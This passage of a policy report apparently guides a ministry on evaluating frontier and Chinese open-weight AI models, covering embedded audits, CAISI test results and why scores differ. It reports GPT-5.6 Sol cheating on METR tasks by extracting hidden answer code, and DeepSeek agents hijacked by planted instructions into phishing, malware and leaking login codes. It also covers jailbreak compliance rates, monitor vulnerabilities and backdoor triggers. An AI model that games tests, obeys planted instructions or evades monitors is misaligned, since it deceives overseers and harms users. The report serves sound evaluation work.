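He makes an exception for Goodfire, whose work looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so a buyer who wants an independent judgement should look to the other three assessors.

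### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between the September pledges and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. The news came out on 1 October. OpenAI accuses them of sharing sensitive information, including with an external review group, without following proper procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, which draws on AFP and Wall Street Journal reports.

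The three wrote to OpenAI's board that they had acted within the limits of their jobs and that their dismissal was frightening for their remaining colleagues. OpenAI denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns, but it has not published enough for an outsider to judge what the three shared or which rule they broke. The three later said they were worried that the company was backing away from embedded evaluation. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". He said that embedded auditing would fail if the auditors were in effect hired to do a specific job.

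Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make embedded evaluation there less effective. Employees now know they can be fired for giving information to outside reviewers in the wrong way. Many will probably keep to the approved list and say less than they know. A clear written rule protecting anyone who answers an embedded evaluator's questions would help, and it would not require OpenAI to make any secrets public.

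In their letter, the researchers mainly warned that models' reasoning traces could become too opaque for people to supervise. An OpenAI research manager replied in an internal note that he fully agreed with their recommendations. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had acknowledged in early September that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. So OpenAI's own staff have already raised doubts about the fourth claim that Apollo is to assess.

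### Early results

The new agreements had produced no public report by early November. METR's list of publications, whose latest entry is dated 5 November, includes nothing from the team that Anthropic admitted in October. Transluce starts in December, and if Apollo began when it announced its four-month pilot, the pilot will end in mid-March 2027. Two exercises that METR carried out under separate, earlier arrangements give some idea of what to expect.

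From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, and they found several new vulnerabilities. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in which the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The new terms for Apollo and Transluce are better in that respect.

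In its other exercise, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reviewed internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The uncertainty is wide, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

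METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No test of a released model could have produced this finding, which is probably the best evidence so far that deep access is worth the effort. Anthropic let METR publish it a few weeks before a planned public share sale.

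But outsiders cannot check much of the work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that "we redacted a lot". He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show others how to go faster, according to the statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is serious, because publishing the details could add to the risk METR was measuring. A government with cleared staff could read the full version without that danger, but these agreements do not give any government the right to do so.

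### Developers in other countries

It is unclear whether any developer outside the United States has admitted evaluators on similar terms.

A foreign developer could copy several of the terms without any change in the law. It could let evaluators work at its offices, with an escort and on company devices, as OpenAI did in July. It could also let them publish a list of the requests it refused. Attestation would work across borders too, although an attestation is worth less if nobody can penalise the company for a false one.

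Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from an American nonprofit that it chose itself. A Chinese developer would probably trust an American team even less, particularly one that also works for governments, and the Chinese government might forbid the developer to share training records with foreigners. The evaluator's right to protest publicly about redactions also has force only if the developer cares what readers of the protest think of it, and a company that gives its model away and has no foreign customers may not care.

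The ministry cannot place anyone inside Model B's developer, which does not answer its letters. It can still use Apollo's four claims as a checklist. With the weights, the ministry's evaluator can try to provoke subversion and study whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it, which covers the second and fourth claims. The ministry can gather some evidence on the third by recording how the model behaves in its own offices. Only the developer's records and staff could settle the first claim, about what training rewarded, and the ministry would have to decide without them.

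## Testing models built abroad

A government that cannot inspect a foreign developer can still download its model and test it. CAISI, the US centre, has published such tests of Chinese models since September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. The ministry could use much of the same method for Model B.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

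CAISI published its first evaluation in the series on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) included both public benchmarks and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's online service.

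The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 74%.

CAISI also found DeepSeek more expensive to use. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but CAISI counted the full cost of finishing a task, including retries. A ministry that runs the weights on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity rather than tokens, so it would have to redo this calculation.

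The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, as CAISI defines it, an attacker puts malicious instructions into the emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads, to divert it from its task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated office, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. In one of these tests, Ticong reported, the older R1 model tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of attempts, compared with 4% for the American models.

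CAISI then tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model stops refusing. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Finally, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The rates were low. In one set of questions, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

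### Which comparisons were like for like

Three of the four American models were closed services, and only gpt-oss had open weights. Comparing open models with closed ones is a fair way to find out which country has the most capable model, but a ministry that has decided to run a model on its own machines can choose only between open ones. CAISI's next evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, included the figures needed to compare open models with each other. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

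| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss (open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | Kimi K2 Thinking (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
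| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks. Among the open models, however, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight and lost only on hacking. The headline finding that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance was therefore true of the closed models and mostly untrue of the open one. (gpt-oss is a much smaller model, so this isn't a perfectly even match either.)

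The jailbreak figures are harder to interpret because a closed service can have filters around the model, while downloaded weights have only the refusals trained into them. DeepSeek also relies on a "risk control system" around its own service, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, so the 94% describes only the bare model. The 8% may partly reflect filters. NIST's announcement gives no separate figure for gpt-oss, which would have been the fairest comparison.

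The 94% figure is still the relevant one for the ministry, because it would be running the bare model unless it added its own filters. The figure might be too high for someone using DeepSeek's website, though perhaps not by much. Lingua Sinica's testers also got dangerous instructions out of the website, using a simple jailbreak that took them about five minutes.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

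Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published the results on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The published results cover capability, political censorship and downloads, but not hijacking or jailbreaks.

CAISI asked its political questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and also put them to GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those from September because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

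CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in much more detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished the report on 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. The centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up for mistakes before relying on its own results. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so omitting it would have understated the model's ability.

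CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It was close to the best closed models on familiar science and mathematics tests, but clearly behind them on software and hacking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 91.4%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained on.

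GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek on the hijacking tests. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. It then used an automated system that keeps revising an attack until it succeeds. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI was using different tests by then, so the results don't measure how much Chinese models had improved since September. Still, a buyer should no longer assume that a Chinese model is easy to hijack.

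The safeguard results depended on how CAISI made the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

CAISI turned off the filters around the American models when measuring capability and turned them on when measuring safeguards. This is the right design for both kinds of test. The report has no section on cost or political content.

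CAISI tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and before its weights were due for release. The institutes ran only a few hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, and called the results preliminary. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models managed the most serious kind of attack, running their own code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 managed it on none.

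The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. NIST points out that the simulated network had no defenders.

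The institutes again tested the American models with their filters off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not block any of its attempted attacks. So the gap in what an ordinary criminal could get from these models is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report, three points lower than in the joint test two weeks later. Such a small difference could come from the set-up or from chance, but it is a reason to compare models only within the same report.

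### The dispute over neutrality

In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had measured three models from one Chinese company, which is not enough to support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without the usual restrictions, calls NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. His best point is that someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends their prompts to China, but someone who runs the weights locally does not. He accuses NIST of blurring this distinction by counting downloads as part of a national-security risk. He also notes that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware.

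One of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open, so Hartford is wrong that CAISI left out other open models, though one was too few. He also objects to the private benchmarks because nobody outside can reproduce the results. That is a real drawback, but the GLM-5.2 report shows why an evaluator needs private benchmarks. GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and about 36 points behind on the private PortBench. CAISI could reduce the reproducibility problem by letting another country's institute run its private tests and publish the results.

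As for his complaint about political bias, CAISI did put its questions about Chinese narratives to the American models, which is where the 2 to 3% comes from, but it did not ask any model about narratives that the American government favours. CAISI was following its instructions, since the Action Plan covers only Chinese narratives, but a ministry in a third country would want to know about both.

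CAISI also tests American models, often before release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, who frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But it does not seem to publish a series of reports on American models comparable to its series on Chinese ones. The public reports use American models mainly as a standard that Chinese models fail to reach, and readers learn much less about the American models' weaknesses.

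There is good evidence that CAISI reports its numbers honestly. It has published results inconvenient for its political superiors, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and, in May 2026, a finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most benchmarks. For that evaluation, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks in advance so that it could not choose them to suit a conclusion. NIST's pages on Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no statements from politicians.

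The centre's later critics complain that it publishes too little about China. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan calls for them. He asked whether it would test future Chinese models for both and why it had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports". He wanted answers by 1 September. There is no public sign of a reply to him or to Hartford.

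The White House may soon have more control over CAISI. In October it was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report by the news site The Information. That is a reason to worry more about which reports CAISI is allowed to publish than about whether it falsifies its scores. A buyer can use the tables and the description of the method, and can ignore the press quotes.

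### What a test of downloaded weights leaves unsettled

A model may behave differently under conditions the evaluator did not think to try. The Kimi K2 Thinking results are a mild example. An evaluator who asked the political questions only in English would have measured 7% and missed the 26% result in Chinese. CAISI found the difference because Chinese was an obvious language to try.

A planted trigger would be much harder to find. A model might misbehave only when it reads a particular sequence of four words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^16 such sequences, and an evaluator testing a million every second would need more than 300 years to try them all. Access to the weights makes the search easier, but no existing method can rule out a trigger.

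CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors, but none of these four evaluations reports a search for them. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, no solid evidence has ever supported officials' fear that Chinese models contain backdoors. The ministry should treat whether Model B has one as an open question, as it would for an American model whose training it could not inspect. It can limit the damage a backdoor could do by keeping the model off the internet and away from systems it doesn't need.

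The model people use may also differ from the one the evaluator downloaded. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service, or of another company's copy of the model, could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A host can add filters, compress the model or change the standing instructions. If the ministry bought access to Model B through a cloud company, it would need to repeat at least the security tests on that service.

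Test results may not carry over to derivative models either. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to the DeepSeek model, there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model's answer was that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A buyer of a derivative model therefore needs a test of that particular model, although one experiment by a company that sells customised models does not show that distillation always removes censorship.

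CAISI did not test how GLM-5.2 behaves once a user has removed its safeguards. It left the trained-in refusals in place in every model, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. These results are useful to the ministry, whose staff are unlikely to tamper with the model and mainly need it to resist a malicious email. An agency worried about criminals should give more weight to the capability scores and, ideally, repeat the tests with the refusals removed.

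### What Chinese developers publish themselves

An evaluator could fill some of these gaps if developers published their own safety results. In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by the day of release, according to The Indian Express. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably disclosed something that did not meet the firm's definition of safety results.

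Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis looked for safety test results in model cards, release notes and technical reports. To count, a result had to concern a named model and report a measurement or a substantive conclusion, for instance about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model for safety did not count. SemiAnalysis's total consists of 741 models meant for products and 116 research models.

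The 3.6% figure probably understates how common disclosure is for the models that matter most. SemiAnalysis did not count a result for a company's main model toward that model's other sizes and versions. A developer that released a model in six sizes and published results only for the largest would get credit for one release in six. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by these percentages because the companies name and divide their models differently.

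The percentage is also hard to judge because SemiAnalysis did not provide an American one for comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major releases, but their percentage could also be low if every minor version counted. A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. CAISI's experience with GLM-5.2 fits this finding, since Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

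Baptista makes clear in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that SemiAnalysis measured what companies publish, and that the companies may well do more in private. DeepSeek says it assesses safety and red-teams its models throughout development, according to Mint, and Alibaba and Tencent describe their own safety frameworks. An outsider cannot check any of this without results for a particular model.

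According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's capabilities. A national framework, updated in September 2026, warns that models may deceive evaluators or hide what they can do, but it imposes no binding duties based on a model's capabilities.

### Tests by other countries

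China has no public equivalent of CAISI's series. Its counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing organisations that mainly represents the country abroad. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself in June 2025. Huawei says the version of DeepSeek's R1 it made with Zhejiang University blocks nearly all common threats, but this is a developer's claim about its own product.

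The British institute's part in the Kimi K3 test is Europe's clearest example of a government body evaluating a Chinese model. Japan, South Korea and the EU's AI Office do not appear to have published a comparable series of evaluations.

American models are tested abroad, mostly in Britain. UK AISI was running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the hacking tests that went wrong in July, and Singapore's institute took part in the trial with Google's Gemini. These tests mostly depend on the developer's cooperation, because the leading American models are closed. If the developer refuses, a government can test only the public service, with its filters on. Most countries can therefore examine a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than the American model they might buy instead.

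## Making results from different evaluators and countries comparable

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so the ministry may find several reports on Model B from different countries. Their scores may differ even if all the evaluators are competent and honest. Before using the reports together, the ministry needs to know how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the way each evaluator tested it.

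### Why competent evaluators get different scores

Two evaluators can choose different tasks, test in different languages, give the model different budgets and disagree about what counts as a success. They can also put the model in different harnesses (the software around it, including tools, memory and instructions). They also differ in elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do.

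To elicit a model's capabilities, the AI Security Institute rewrites prompts, adjusts the model's settings, fine-tunes it, gets round its safeguards and builds software that lets it use files or the internet. The institute considers it an open question how much of this work each model in a comparison should get. If an evaluator spends three weeks on one model and two days on another, the scores partly measure the evaluator's effort. Scores can also be too high if the evaluator tunes its prompts on the test tasks, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and testing.

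Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to elicit a model's capabilities in different ways. An evaluator concerned about misuse by amateurs should write prompts as an amateur would, while one concerned about misuse by a foreign intelligence service should use every technique it has. These evaluators will get different scores for the same model, and both scores can be correct.

The token budget alone can change a result a great deal. Lyptus Research measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder reported that this time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. Two evaluators using these different budgets would therefore have reported very different time horizons even if neither had made a mistake.

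### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and goal by trial and error, and scores higher by using fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Memory is very useful in a game whose rules the player has to discover, which probably explains most of the gap.

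| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. Astra got 62.7% in the Standard harness at "max" and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness at "high". With both at "high", the gap is 45 points rather than 37. The harness mattered much more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness easily beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard one.

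News coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that compression and retained reasoning tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI benefits from a harness that suits its models, but customers can use these features too. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

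An overseer comparing developers should use the Standard score. Someone buying OpenAI's service will probably get performance closer to the Provider Adapter score. The higher score is the better guide to how dangerous a model could be, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best.

If the ministry compares a bare copy of Model B with Astra running in OpenAI's own harness, the results will partly reflect the difference in software. Its evaluator can reduce this problem by building a harness that keeps Model B's reasoning between turns, which takes work but doesn't require the developer's help.

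### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

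| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, although both come from the same attempts by the same model. METR considers none of the estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that METR needs to measure a capable model.

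The rule for scoring cheating also affects the ranking. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would apparently be far ahead of both.

METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might see less cheating and get different results even with the same scoring rule.

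METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but an overseer should not count it as fully independent of OpenAI's own testing.

### A worked example: 62% and 48%

Suppose two evaluators each give Model B 100 tasks. Evaluator 1 reports that the model solved 62%, and Evaluator 2 reports 48%. The ministry should first check whether chance could explain the gap.

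The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew another 100 tasks from the same pool. For a success rate p over n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

- Evaluator 1: √(0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.
- Evaluator 2: √(0.48 × 0.52/100) ≈ 0.050, or 5.0 points.
- The difference between them: √(0.049² + 0.050²) ≈ 0.070, or 7.0 points.
- The 95% interval for the difference: 14 ± 1.96 × 7.0, or about 0 to 28 points.

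The true difference could therefore be close to zero or very large. With 400 tasks per evaluator and the same percentages, the interval would be about 7 to 21 points.

This calculation assumes that the evaluators drew their tasks independently. If they used the same 100 tasks, they can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing results task by task. Suppose Model B solved 20 tasks only for Evaluator 1 and six only for Evaluator 2, and the evaluators got the same result on the other 74. The difference is still 14 points, but its standard error falls to √(20 + 6 − 14²/100)/100, or about 4.9 points. The interval is now about 4 to 24 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

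Evaluators can also use statistical models to estimate how difficult each task is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. NIST's *New Report* introduces a 2026 guide that CAISI and another NIST laboratory wrote on these models.

Once the ministry has ruled out chance, it has to find out whether the evaluators tested the same version of Model B. If one of them used a compressed copy or a host's filtered version, the difference in results reflects a real difference between the systems tested. If file hashes show that both ran identical weights and their records show no added filters, the difference more likely comes from their testing methods.

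The logs of individual attempts can show which part of the method affected the scores. Suppose 12 of Evaluator 2's 52 failures came when the model ran out of tokens. If all 12 had succeeded with a larger budget, Evaluator 2's score would have been 60%, so the budget could explain up to 12 points of the 14-point gap between the evaluators. Suppose also that in five of Evaluator 1's successes, the model found the answer online. Counting those as failures would lower Evaluator 1's score to 57%.

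If the logs don't settle the matter, each evaluator can run both methods on its own copy. The invented results below show what the ministry might see.

| | Evaluator 1's method | Evaluator 2's method |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1's copy | 62% | 49% |
| Evaluator 2's copy | 61% | 48% |

Changing the method lowers the score by 13 points on either copy, and changing the copy lowers it by one point, so the method accounts for nearly all of the difference. If the scores had depended on the copy, the ministry would need to find out which copy its supplier uses.

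### How many months behind

Governments often want to know how far foreign models trail their own. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large that lead should be and getting no clear answer. There is also no agreed figure for the current lead.

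Three 2026 estimates of how far models lag behind the frontier range from four to eight months. One is from CAISI, another is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the third is from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | Models compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading US models | Five fields, with some private tests | About 8 months |
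| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models with best closed models | A broad index, mostly of public benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading closed models | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It works as follows:

1. CAISI records whether each model solved each task. Its trend covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro took nine of the benchmarks, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
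2. CAISI assumes that each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when the two are equal.
3. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. It gives the five fields equal weight, and does the same for the benchmarks within each field.
4. It puts the capabilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task.
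5. It plots the scores against release dates and fits trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 12.5 (3^2.3), so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Overall, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

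DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's results and CAISI's seem to differ mostly because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on the public GPQA-Diamond questions, close to Opus 4.6's 91%, but it scored 44% on CAISI's private PortBench test, where Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer naturally reports the tests on which its model does well, and it may also have trained the model to do well on them.

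CAISI's method has weaknesses. CAISI tested V4 Pro on only one hacking benchmark, gave it as much weight as the three mathematics benchmarks combined, and estimated the score from a subset of the tasks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard tools were developed for human testing. AI benchmarks usually involve fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' capabilities may fall into clusters. CAISI's stated margin of 28 points either way could therefore be too narrow.

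Epoch AI uses a more generous rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. If Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the older model's, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

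For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). It had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the stricter rule, but it may have under the generous one, because the margins of error overlap widely.

Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones, and developers of closed models do not always release their best models. Epoch's average gap of eight points was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch's data could therefore support an estimate of four, six or eight months.

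UK AISI found that GLM-5.2's lag behind the best models differed between two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

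DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on UK AISI's short hacking tasks, compared with eight months in CAISI's overall estimate. Both figures can be right, because a model can be further behind in software engineering or abstract reasoning than in hacking. Even the two institutes' hacking results are not directly comparable, because CAISI allowed one million tokens by its own weighted count, while UK AISI allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

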